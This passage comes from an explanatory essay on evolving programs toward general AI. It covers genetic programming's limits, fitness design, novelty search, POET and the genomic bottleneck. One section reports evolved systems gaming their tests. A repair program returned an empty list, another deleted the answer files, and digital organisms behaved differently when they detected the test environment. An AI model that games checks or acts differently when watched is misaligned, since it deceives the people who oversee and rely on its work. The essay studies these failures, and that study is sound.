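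Linear genetic programming writes the program as a list of instructions instead. *Reinforced Linear Genetic Programming* (2026) explains that these instructions, like machine code, work on registers, which are small numbered memory slots. The formula above would take two instructions, one to store *x* · *x* in a register and one to add *x* to it. Mutation changes part of an instruction, inserts a new one or deletes an old one, and crossover can cut two lists and swap their tails.

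### Why code is brittle

The number of possible programs grows very fast with their length. With 50 possible instructions, there are 50²⁰ programs of 20 instructions, or about 10³⁴. *Galop* (Roy and Kelly, 2026) describes one of the fastest current systems, which evolved 2.15 billion programs for 100 generations on a single graphics processor in about 2.2 hours, or roughly 27 million programs a second. At that speed, trying every 20-instruction program would take about 10¹⁹ years.

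A genetic algorithm can still succeed in a large space. There are also about 10³⁴ strings of 113 bits, and a genetic algorithm can quickly find the one that is all 1s if each additional 1 raises the score, as in the five-bit example. With programs, the score seldom rises this steadily as the code gets closer to a correct solution.

One reason is that what a piece of code does depends on the code around it. An instruction that adds register 3 to register 1 is useful only if earlier instructions have put the right numbers in those registers. When crossover moves the instruction into another program, register 3 may hold something unrelated, and then the same instruction no longer does the same job.

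Loops and memory make this worse by multiplying the effect of a small change. A simple program might set a total to zero, loop through a list adding each number to the total, and then print the total. For the list 3, 5, 8, it prints 16. If a mutation moves the instruction that sets the total to zero inside the loop, the program prints 8, because the total resets to zero before each addition. If a mutation deletes the instruction that advances to the next number, the loop never ends. Both mutated programs are one edit away from a correct one, but a test that checks only the final answer may score them no higher than random code.

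Koza wrote in 1994 that anyone who had debugged a program would understandably doubt that natural selection could produce one. In 2009, Woodward and Bai surveyed the field and found that most published work involved evolving logical or arithmetic formulas that could not loop or use memory, and that no evolved program had more than two nested loops (one loop inside another). They took this to be a limit of the method and blamed brittle code and crossover that ignores context.

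### Yampolskiy's review

Yampolskiy took up the question in 2018, after posting as an April Fool's joke that Google was laying off programmers because evolving neural networks would write its software. Several journalists asked him for interviews. He wondered why experts knew at once that it was a joke, and found no standard answer.

In his review, he looked for non-trivial software that had been evolved from scratch and without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant that the process could use existing software libraries but could not start with an earlier version of the program. He concluded that nobody had evolved such a program, and that the field's celebrated "human-competitive" results were all optimisations of particular designs.

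Yampolskiy's main example of exaggeration was *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017), which he thought would have been more honestly titled "Brute Forcing Strings". *AI Programmer* describes a system that evolves programs in a language with only eight instructions, such as "add one to the current memory cell" and "print it". The system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi", and the program ended in stray code with unmatched brackets. A program that prints "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations.

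Yampolskiy's criticism is partly fair. To evolve a program that prints a sentence, the user must put the sentence in the fitness function, so the search produces nothing the user did not already have. But Yampolskiy leaves out the system's better results. Becker and Gottschlich also evolved a program that reverses any string the user types, which took only 2,600 generations, and one that continues the Fibonacci sequence from two starting numbers. Reversing a string took fewer generations than printing "hi", probably because it needs only a short loop, whereas printing a letter means building its numerical code out of small increments. The number of generations is therefore a poor guide to how sophisticated a program is. Still, a programmer could write any of these programs in well under an hour.

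Yampolskiy then considered ten possible explanations for the failure.

| Possible explanation | Yampolskiy's response |
|---|---|
| Programmers have implemented evolution incorrectly | Highly unlikely, given the thousands of scientists who have worked on it |
| The algorithms do not represent real evolution | Then the theory needs more detail, and its supporters should simulate the detailed version |
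| Fitness functions are inadequate | Perhaps the method's Achilles heel, but human programmers and biological evolution succeed under the same constraint |
| No general method can tell whether a program will ever halt | Human programmers have the same problem, and a time limit deals with it |
| Tests cannot prove that a program is correct | Nobody proves most human-written software correct either |
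| Evolved programs satisfy the letter of a specification but not its intention | Human-written programs do this too |
| Simulated environments are too simple | The Internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are complex enough |
| Computers are too slow | Very likely |
| No smooth path of improvements leads to complex software | Possible, but genetic programming would then be misguided, and by analogy the standard account of the origin of species would be wrong |
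| Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete | An extraordinary claim that requires ruling out everything else first |

He settled on a lack of computing power, relying on the estimates of evolution's total computation. Yet he writes in his conclusion that evolution fails on software because the space of working programs is large and discrete, and because fitness does not change smoothly across it. That is very nearly the ninth explanation, which he had resisted. Faster computers will eventually solve the problem if speed is all that is missing, but they will help very little if there is no path of small improvements.

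We can't use the estimates of evolution's computation to decide between them, because those estimates are for evolving brains. Writing an hour's worth of software should not require repeating animal evolution, and Yampolskiy gives no estimate for this smaller task.

### Fitness and environment reconsidered

Yampolskiy rejects the explanation from fitness functions too quickly, because neither of his comparisons holds. A human programmer can use a pass-or-fail test of the finished program because he or she understands the task and can tell when a half-written program is getting closer to working. An evolutionary search lacks that understanding and, as with Toffoli's camera, needs a score that rewards the intermediate stages. The comparison with biological evolution fails because biological evolution had no specification to meet.

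AI Programmer illustrates the difficulty. To evolve a program that responds differently to three menu choices, Becker and Gottschlich had to add a bonus for using more memory cells and a penalty for reusing the same print instruction. They knew roughly what the solution should look like and built some of that knowledge into the score.

The argument about environments has a similar flaw. The Internet's complexity can guide evolution only if it affects which programs reproduce, and does so in steps that primitive programs can manage. Yampolskiy cites the self-modifying viruses on the Internet, but people write those viruses.

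A recent experiment shows how much the arrangement of tasks can matter. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a simulated world with half a million random 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old and simple processor. When two programs met, the computer ran their combined code, and a program reproduced only if its own instructions copied it over its neighbour. *Computational Life* (2024) had already shown that self-copying programs can arise from random code in this way, with no fitness function.

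Cicala and colleagues added the task of evaluating a polynomial, and programs that succeeded met other programs more often. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs needed loops to multiply. Isolated populations given one complex polynomial consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Complex solutions emerged reliably when the researchers divided the population among 32 polynomials of varying difficulty and drew about one partner in twenty from the whole population. Solutions to easy polynomials then spread and became starting points for harder ones.

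This is good evidence that the choice of tasks can decide whether evolution succeeds, though only for tiny programs. It also shows a weakness in Yampolskiy's definition. Fitting a self-copying routine and a cubic polynomial into 32 bytes might well take a programmer an hour, but nobody would call the result complex software.

Results on ordinary programming exercises are less encouraging. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, tested PushGP, a long-established genetic programming system, on 25 tasks from coding competitions and programming courses. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations, guided by 200 examples, and counted as a success only if the final program also passed 2,000 new examples. In 100 runs per task, PushGP solved 17 tasks at least once and never solved the other eight. It succeeded in 82 runs on Fizz Buzz, a beginners'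 exercise that replaces certain numbers with words, but in only one to three on several other tasks.

PushGP's success also comes partly from lexicase selection, which chooses parents by their results on individual test cases instead of their total error. A program that is the only one to solve a difficult case can then reproduce even if its total error is high. Hernandez and colleagues report that, in earlier work, standard lexicase selection solved 13 of the same 25 tasks, and a variant that used a different sample of the cases each time solved 17.

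So far, more computing has helped most on problems that avoid the main difficulty. Roy and Kelly used billions of programs to fit formulas to data, in a system that does not support loops or conditional jumps. A graphics processor works best when many threads execute the same instruction, so programs that take different paths on different inputs could make it much less efficient.

### How much damage random edits do

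Working code is less brittle than people often assume. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly copied, deleted or swapped statements or low-level instructions in 22 programs, including widely used tools such as grep and bzip2. They edited only code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8 percent of the altered programs still passed every test, and even the most fragile program did so after 21.2 percent of the edits.

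Four small sorting programs survived about 27 percent of edits even when the tests covered every instruction, so weak tests probably don't fully explain this result. The researchers also examined 35 surviving versions of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Many edits are harmless because a task can be done in several ways. For example, a program that sorts the two halves of a list separately can start with either half.

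Geneticists call a mutation neutral if it doesn't affect fitness. Schulte and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16 percent of mutations that change a gene's product are effectively neutral in fruit flies, and about 30 percent in humans and their close relatives. The comparison with software is rough, because the software edits only rearranged sensible code that people had written. Still, it is hard to argue that code cannot evolve simply because it is more fragile than DNA.

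Evolution needs some mutations that improve a program, not just ones the program survives. Neutral mutations can help indirectly by letting a population spread to variants that are one mutation away from an improvement. Schulte and colleagues made 250 successive neutral edits to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions. In another experiment, they planted a bug in each of 11 programs and produced 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using any test that could detect the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug.

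Genetic improvement exploits this property by evolving existing software, usually to repair bugs or make it run faster. By 2012, researchers had tried evolutionary repair on more than 100 real bugs from open-source projects. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) confirmed that Java programs also tolerate random edits, and noted that several neutral mutations can combine to make a program pass a new test. Yampolskiy's "from scratch" condition excludes all of this work. That condition is reasonable if the goal is to replace programmers, but it is a strange way to imitate nature, which has been modifying working organisms since the first cell.

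### A minimal model of why evolution works

In 2024 Stephen Wolfram proposed a very simple model, described in the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, to explain why random mutation and selection work at all. The genotype is a table of rules for a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that all update at each step. The table gives a cell's next colour for every combination of its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. With three colours there are 27 combinations, and the outcome for one of them is fixed, so there are 3²⁶ possible tables, or about 2.5 trillion. The phenotype is the pattern that grows from a single coloured cell.

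Fitness is the number of steps before the pattern dies out. Wolfram starts with a table that kills every pattern immediately and changes one entry at a time. He keeps a change if the pattern lasts at least as long as before but still dies eventually. In almost all runs the lifetime keeps rising, with long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Three runs reached 107, 162 and 723 steps.

Neutral mutations are essential. In one case, the pattern used only 18 of the 26 free entries, so the other eight could take any of 6,561 combinations without changing it. Changes to such entries can build up without effect until a further mutation brings them into use and the pattern changes greatly. In a smaller family of 524,288 rules, Wolfram could check every possibility. A series of single mutations, none of which reduced fitness, could reach all but two of the 77 distinct patterns that eventually died out.

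The model shows that a discrete space of rules can have plenty of upward paths, which counts against Yampolskiy's conclusion. But the search is easier than it would be in ordinary software, for two reasons. Every table is a valid rule, so no mutation can produce a syntax error. The goal is also loose, since any long-lived pattern will do. A software specification is often more like a demand for a pattern that lasts exactly 300 steps, and one family of about two billion rules has no such pattern, although it has one that lasts 308.

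### AutoML-Zero

The most impressive programs to come from mutating code without a language model are learning algorithms. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) set out in *AutoML-Zero* to evolve them from basic mathematics. Each candidate has one part that sets up its memory, one that makes a prediction, and one that then adjusts the memory based on the right answer. The system offers 65 operations, roughly those a student learns by the end of high school, but no derivatives. Evolution starts with empty programs. In each cycle, the system picks a few candidates at random, copies the best of them, usually with a mutation, and deletes the oldest member of the population. A mutation adds or removes an instruction, changes one of its arguments, or rewrites an entire part at random.

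Good algorithms are extremely rare in this space. Even when the task was to fit a linear relationship and programs could use only the operations needed, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard method. For other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in 10¹². Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. On data from a small neural network, random search found no solution.

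Evolution did find a learning algorithm in an experiment by Real and colleagues, but the result depended on the fitness test. When they scored programs on a single task, the search wrote the right weights into the program. When they used many tasks, each requiring different weights, the search produced a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the error calculation behind gradient descent. The researchers helped the search considerably by allowing only the operations such networks need and fixing the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

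They then removed those restrictions and searched for programs that could tell apart two kinds of tiny image, such as two kinds of animal or vehicle. The search ran 10,000 processes for five days, each testing 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms a second, or 9 to 43 trillion in total if they all kept up that pace. The best algorithm classified 84.1 percent of new images correctly, compared with 82.2 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network and 77.7 percent for a simpler linear method. It included several techniques that researchers had invented separately, such as adding noise to the input and normalising the size of each adjustment.

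AutoML-Zero is strong evidence against Yampolskiy's suggestion that progress in genetic programming came mostly from searching more of the space, much as random search would. Its search succeeded because accuracy is a graded score, so each small discovery made the program a little better and gave later mutations something to build on.

It is less clear whether AutoML-Zero meets his challenge. A programmer could write such a network in an hour or less, but would need far longer if they had to invent backpropagation first. People also supplied the loop that feeds examples to the program, and had to make some adjustments by hand before an evolved algorithm worked well on new tasks. The programs cannot contain loops or call functions, so evolution would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Still, learning algorithms are a promising target for work toward strong AI because,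 like Turing's child machine, an evolved learning algorithm does not need to contain everything it will eventually know.

### Plausible mutations

Crossover is very effective on simple strings but has contributed little to these results. A preliminary version of crossover did not help AutoML-Zero, and Hernandez and colleagues ran PushGP without crossover because PushGP's best-performing settings rely on mutation alone. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) consider finding good computational versions of crossover an open problem.

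Better mutations may matter more. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat argued around 1980 that early attempts to evolve programs had failed because they generated changes blindly and relied entirely on testing to filter them. He thought a search should use rules of thumb to propose only changes that are likely to help. He also suggested that nature works similarly, with genomes that have evolved to favour useful kinds of mutation.

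A mild version of the biological part of this hypothesis is that evolution has organised genomes so that random changes more often have useful effects. Baum's view of the genome as an evolved representation is close to this. It would be an overstatement to say that genomes produce the particular mutations an animal will need.

Knierim and colleagues showed on a small scale how much the choice of changes can matter in software. They looked for self-copying programs among random strings of 64 bytes, in a language closely related to AI Programmer's. When every byte value was equally likely, they had to test an average of 29 million programs to find one. They then drew half of the bytes from a group containing the meaningful instructions and the value 64, which helps a program copy itself exactly one program-length further along. The average fell about 300-fold, to 94,000. Letting random programs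 run and rewrite each other, as in the "primordial soup" experiments, took about 5 million.

The researchers could choose such a helpful distribution because they knew what a self-copying program has to do. A search for a program that nobody knows how to write would need some other source of plausible mutations.

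## What to select for when the goal is general intelligence

A good mutation helps an evolutionary search only if the fitness test gives it a better score. People can write such a test for fitting a formula or sorting a list. Nobody has written one for general intelligence, and the LessWrong thread on Deutsch's essay left open whether an imperfect one might be good enough.

### What partial credit is worth

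Suppose the goal is to find a secret string of 40 bits, one of about 1.1 trillion possibilities. If the test reveals only whether a guess is completely right, all wrong strings score the same, and the fitness landscape is flat except at the correct string. Selection has no differences to act on until a guess happens to be correct. Even a program that never repeats a guess needs about 550 billion guesses on average.

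Now suppose the test reveals how many bits are right. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes a simple search that can use this information. It starts with a random string, copies it while flipping each bit with a small probability (here, one in 40), and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. If *s* bits are still wrong, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about *s*/(40*e*), or *s*/109. Producing such a copy therefore takes about 109/*s* trials on average, which is five or six when 20 bits are wrong and 109 when only one is.

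Adding up these waits, from 20 wrong bits down to one, gives about 390 trials. The true average is lower because some copies correct two bits at once, and a more exact formula in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) gives about 330. Partial credit makes the search more than a billion times faster, but whoever wrote the test already had to know the secret string.

### From bit strings to minds

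A pass-or-fail Turing test is like the first version of the puzzle. Nearly all random programs produce no conversation, so a judge would fail them all and selection would have no basis for favoring one over another.

As an example of how an imperfect test might still help, the commenter who defended the evolutionary route described evolving programs that predict whether other programs will ever halt. Anyone can partly check a prediction by running the program for a while. If a candidate predicts that a program will never halt and it halts after 500 steps, the prediction was wrong. If the program is still running after a million steps, the prediction is a little more likely to be right. The candidates could also compete by trying to fool each other, so the test would get harder as they improved. The commenter thought such a contest might conceivably produce AGI eventually.

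So a judge can be useful without being perfect. But the score for the 40-bit string also distinguished between even very bad candidates, and a higher score always meant that a string was closer to the answer. A test of intelligence may do neither. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) repeats an example from the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. The test can't guide selection until something about as intelligent as a child exists.

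### Rewarding the intermediate steps

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues measured how much difference intermediate rewards make. They used Avida, a software world in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Every population descended from a program with 50 instructions, of which it needed 15 to copy itself. The other 35 did nothing.

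A program ran faster, and so reproduced faster, if it performed logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The hardest function, EQU, compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match and a 0 elsewhere. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 where both bits are 1 and a 1 elsewhere. EQU takes at least five NANDs, along with other instructions that move the numbers into place, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Harder functions earned larger speedups, so performing NAND doubled a program's speed and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

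Each population held 3,600 programs and evolved for as long as the ancestor would have taken to go through nearly 16,000 generations. The researchers then changed which functions they rewarded.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

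The populations that earned nothing for simpler functions failed even though they tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that earned all the rewards. They tested more because their genomes tended to stay short and they bred faster.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Of these, 35 were essential to the function, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions. The path to it included 18 harmful steps. The last of these destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. A search that accepted only improvements could not have taken this route.

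The researchers expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates. This is a good answer for biology, but an engineer who wants to evolve a mind has no list of simpler functions to reward. Lenski and colleagues knew all of theirs and could count the NANDs in each. It is encouraging, though, that populations still evolved EQU when any one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded.

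### Stepping stones that mislead

Rewards for apparent progress can also lead a search away from its goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers outward. To escape, the wearer has to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. Researchers call a fitness landscape deceptive if following the score leads away from the solution.

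Stanley had come across the same pattern by accident on Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing their favourite from a set of variations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, he was evolving an alien face when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he ended up with a sports car. Someone who set out to breed a car would probably have rejected the alien face. Stanley traced the history of other striking pictures on the site and found that nearly all had come from something that looked completely different.

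Lehman and Stanley then tried dropping the objective altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards new behaviour instead. It keeps an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they appeared, and scores each candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population.

They tested it by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. In the ordinary version, fitness was how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. In the novelty version, a robot scored well if it ended up where few others had. A third version selected parents at random. In the hard maze, dead ends led close to the goal, and the robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

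| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as selecting for closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random, because populations gathered in dead ends.

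The last row of the table shows how much novelty search depends on the environment. Without the outer walls, a robot could always reach a new place by moving off into empty space, so selection did not favour getting through the maze. Lehman and Stanley also had to define a behaviour, and they chose the robot's final position, which suits a task of reaching a particular place. For general intelligence, nobody knows what to measure, and endless new behaviours would be useless.

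Later methods combine novelty with performance. Quality-diversity algorithms divide possible behaviours into niches and keep the best candidate in each. For example, a search for walking robots might keep the fastest tall one and the fastest short one. If a mutated copy of one robot does better than the current robot in another niche, it takes that robot's place, so a design that has stopped improving in one niche can be replaced by one that developed in another. A related program, Go-Explore, saved every new situation it reached in a video game, returned to a saved one and explored at random from there. It beat the human world record on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where other learning methods had failed because rewards are rare. However, a game has a limited number of situations, and the program could return to any of them at any time.

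### Passing the test without the skill

A score can keep rising without the candidates acquiring the skill it was meant to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving systems surprised them. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve walking, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another, a system for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting program. It made the program return an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In a different project, an evolved program deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which the test gave every candidate full marks.

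In one story, researchers tested whether simulated animals could learn, an ability that any strong AI would need. They gave the animals food and poison, and changed which objects were edible in each generation so that the animals would have to learn from experience. But networks evolved that scored highly while ignoring almost everything about the objects. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other item. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.

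In another case, Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's reproduction speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage in the real environment.

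These stories show that a test can fail even when the skill is easy to describe, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for being surprising. Sims could see that a falling tower was not walking, and changed the test. If the goal is general intelligence, it may be much harder to tell a real advance from a trick.

### Tests, rivals and worlds without a score

Using many different tests makes cheating harder. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed an extreme version of this in 2007. Their measure places an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and adds up the rewards the agent earns. Simpler environments count for more: an environment's weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, but in 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated it with a large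 set of randomly generated environments.

Some environments in such a battery are very easy, so even primitive agents have something to work on. A trick that works in only one environment is nearly worthless. But the weighting lets an agent score well by mastering simple environments, because one with a 20-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 30-bit description. Giving the harder environments more weight would mean deciding which of them matter for general intelligence, and that was the original question.

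Competition between evolving agents is another way to provide tests of increasing difficulty. When one side improves, the other faces a harder challenge that no person had to design. DeepMind's AlphaStar used a population of competing players to learn the strategy game StarCraft II, and reached the top 0.2 percent of active human players on one gaming platform. But Lehman and Stanley describe three ways such arms races can fail to produce progress. The competitors may settle into a mediocre stalemate, or cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. One side may also become so strong that the other always loses, and then the results no longer show which of the losers is better.

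Clune objects that competition is limited by the world in which it takes place. A program that keeps playing Go against itself will get better at Go, but will never learn to drive or write poetry. The same objection applies to the forum's halting testers. A program could become extremely good at predicting and fooling other programs without learning anything about people or physical objects.

A more radical proposal is to have no explicit test. In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, Channon (1996) argued that people do not understand intelligence well enough to program it, so they need a process whose results can go beyond its specification. Natural evolution is such a process, and it has no evaluation function.

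Channon's example was a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman. Their simulated creatures lived in a world with two farms whose summers came at different times. Creatures gained strength by eating, lost it over time, and could reproduce only if they had enough. Two ways of life evolved that nobody had specified. Farmers stayed in one place, while nomads travelled between the farms, reaching each in its summer. The nomads could not survive without the farmers, because a farm became less productive if nobody used it between their visits.

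Removing the score does not remove the designer's influence, because the rules of the world still determine which creatures survive. In *Computational Evolution*, Humphrys describes a plausible set of rules: creatures get energy from food, use it up by acting, and die if they use too much. He points out that a successful creature might do nothing. A badly designed world can reward the wrong behaviour just as a badly designed test can.

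### Generating the worlds

Clune proposes automating the design of the world as well. He wants researchers to build an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that learns by itself how to produce general AI. He contrasts this with the manual route, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one at a time and then have to work out how to combine them. An AI-GA has three pillars. The first searches for the neural network's structure, the second searches for its learning rules, and the third generates the environments it learns in. Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and the least studied.

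POET, a program that Clune built with Rui Wang, Lehman and Stanley, was an early attempt at the third pillar. It trains simulated two-legged robots on obstacle courses. A short list of numbers describes each course, including the hilliness of the ground, the width of the gaps and the height of the tree stumps. POET starts with one robot on an easy course. When the robot does well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course and tests the existing robots on it. It discards the new course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them. Otherwise, a copy of the robot that did best on the new course starts training there, while the original robots continue on their own courses.

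Robots can also move between courses later, which can correct a bad habit. According to Quanta Magazine, one robot learned to cross flat ground by dragging its knee. It then moved to a course with short stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright, and when it returned to flat ground it was much faster. More training on flat ground might never have corrected the habit, because dragging the knee worked well enough.

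POET could generate only the obstacle courses its parameters could encode, so it could never have produced a door, a swimming pool or a chess problem. In *AI-GAs*, Clune calls for an encoding that could represent any possible learning environment. A generator with so much freedom needs a way to choose among environments, so researchers would still have to write a fitness function, now for environments instead of agents. Clune suggests keeping environments in which agents are still learning, and which agents trained elsewhere master faster than beginners do, but he admits that he does not know the right criterion.

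A rule for choosing environments may still be easier to write than a test of intelligence, because it only has to identify a useful next lesson rather than the final goal. Clune expects such rules to reduce computation by several orders of magnitude compared with natural evolution, but he has no measurement to support this. He also insists that AI-GAs are not an evolutionary approach, since the search could use gradient descent or another method.

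POET's successors rely increasingly on language models to invent the worlds. OMNI-EPIC, which Clune published with three colleagues in 2025, writes environments as code and uses a model of what people find interesting to choose between them. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a system that generates environments for a navigation agent based on the agent's failures. *EnvDreamer* (2026) reports on 20,000 generated 3D environments. Agents trained on them did better on every test of navigating, rearranging and handling objects than agents trained on an earlier set, and kept improving as the number of environments grew.

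These results are good evidence that generated worlds can teach useful skills, though the skills are far narrower than general intelligence. They are weaker evidence about what evolution could do by itself. A language model can supply the judgement that Clune could not reduce to a rule, but only because it was trained on a great deal of human writing about which tasks are interesting and which objects belong together.

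### Evolving without fitness in 2026

*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, July 2026) tests what happens when evolution continues without a fitness function. The experiments take place in Genesis, a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which two chemicals spread and react. It holds 512 agents, each of which can sense the chemicals around it and can move, secrete a chemical or stay idle. Longer genomes use more energy, and the system rejects any offspring whose genome uses too much.

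Sharma began with an ordinary fitness score and gradually reduced its influence to zero. In seven of 12 runs, useful variation continued to appear and persist for the rest of the 10,000 generations. But in all the successful runs, the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off between 140 and 155 on a measure based on how far a record of that behaviour can be compressed.

Genesis also relied heavily on mechanisms to keep it going. One adjusted how hard it was to survive so that 70 to 90 percent of the population stayed viable. Another kept an archive of unusual genotypes and put some back into the population when variety fell too low. Without either one, more than 90 percent of runs failed. So although Sharma had removed the performance score, the system still favoured variety.

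The next experiment tested whether agents could exceed the complexity ceiling by changing their own environment, as beavers do when they build dams. Sharma let them secrete a chemical that others could detect. In a control version, agents paid the energy cost of secretion but the chemical never appeared. After 50,000 generations in each of 20 runs, complexity had not grown in either version. The comparison was well designed, and its result counts against the idea that complexity will grow as soon as agents can alter their environment.

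Sharma then replaced the genotype, which had been a sequence of symbols from a fixed set, with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a compact encoding in which a small network generates the settings of the agent's controller. Sharma also divided the population into species, so that a new design competed mainly with similar ones and had time to improve. In tests with four random starting points, genomes began to grow more complex, which Sharma calls preliminary evidence.

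In the latest version, where the environments evolve alongside the agents, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. When Sharma limited them to 52 nodes, progress stopped at generation 1,200. The detailed checks all used a single random starting point, and some are open to other interpretations. For example, the large network still worked after Sharma removed 80 percent of its connections. Sharma takes this as a sign that the network's abilities are spread throughout it, but most of the connections may have been unnecessary. The agents' behaviour also remained simple. Their choice of actions was about four times as varied as before, but that is still consistent with an agent doing the same thing more than nine times out of ten.

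### Whether fitness is the deeper obstacle

Nature produced intelligence by selecting only for reproduction, a criterion that avoids the main problems of a hand-written test. Every living organism comes from ancestors that reproduced, so selection always has something to improve. Organisms also cannot cheat, because any trick that leaves more descendants meets the criterion. For example, the playing dead that ruined Ofria's experiment would be a good defence against predators in nature.

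Selection for reproduction seldom favours intelligence. Bacteria have reproduced successfully for billions of years without brains. An engineer who selects for reproduction should therefore expect to need much of the computation that natural evolution required. Shulman and Bostrom hoped to reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, partly by selecting for problem-solving alone, but that requires a test that can measure problem-solving at every stage from worm to human. Without such a test, versions of the evolutionary argument that assume less computation lose much of their support.

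In practice, defining fitness is probably a bigger obstacle than the brittleness of code. Avida is the clearest evidence, because only the rewards differed between the populations that often evolved EQU and those that never did. AutoML-Zero likewise produced a learning algorithm only when its score covered many tasks. Evolution has worked best where someone could supply a good score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also requires one, because it relies on automated evaluators to judge programs written by language models.

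A better test would still not be enough if the genotype could not produce anything more complex. In Genesis, the first signs of growth came only after Sharma changed the encoding.

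## What embryonic development does for biological evolution

Sharma's new encoding let a compact genotype generate a larger controller. Animal development takes this much further. An embryo grows a brain from a single cell, and the genome influences that growth without containing a description of the finished brain. Some critics of evolutionary AI think development explains much of natural evolution's success, and that genetic algorithms have disappointed partly because they leave it out. Their reasoning, here called the bottleneck argument, has four premises and a conclusion.

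1. Natural evolution searches over genomes. Mutation changes the genome, and selection acts on the animal that grows from it.
2. A genome is a recipe for growing a brain, not a wiring diagram of one.
3. Growth makes a random change to the genome far more likely to be useful.
4. Artificial evolution mostly leaves growth out.
5. Therefore, nobody should expect artificial evolution to match nature's results.

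The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that nothing else can do for artificial evolution what growth does for animals.

### The arithmetic

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, the connections between them (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024, *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*). Storing one bit for each synapse, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 16,000 times the capacity of the genome.

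In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated that recording where a connection leads takes about 37 bits, not one, when the target could be any of 10¹¹ neurons. He calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

| Description | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the worm *C. elegans* | 7,000 synapses × 8.2 bits | 7 kilobytes |
| Human genome | 3.2 billion base pairs × 2 bits | 0.8 gigabytes |
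| Human synapses, one bit each | 10¹⁴ × 1 bit | 12.5 terabytes |
| Human synapses, with their targets | 10¹⁴ × 37 bits | about 460 terabytes |

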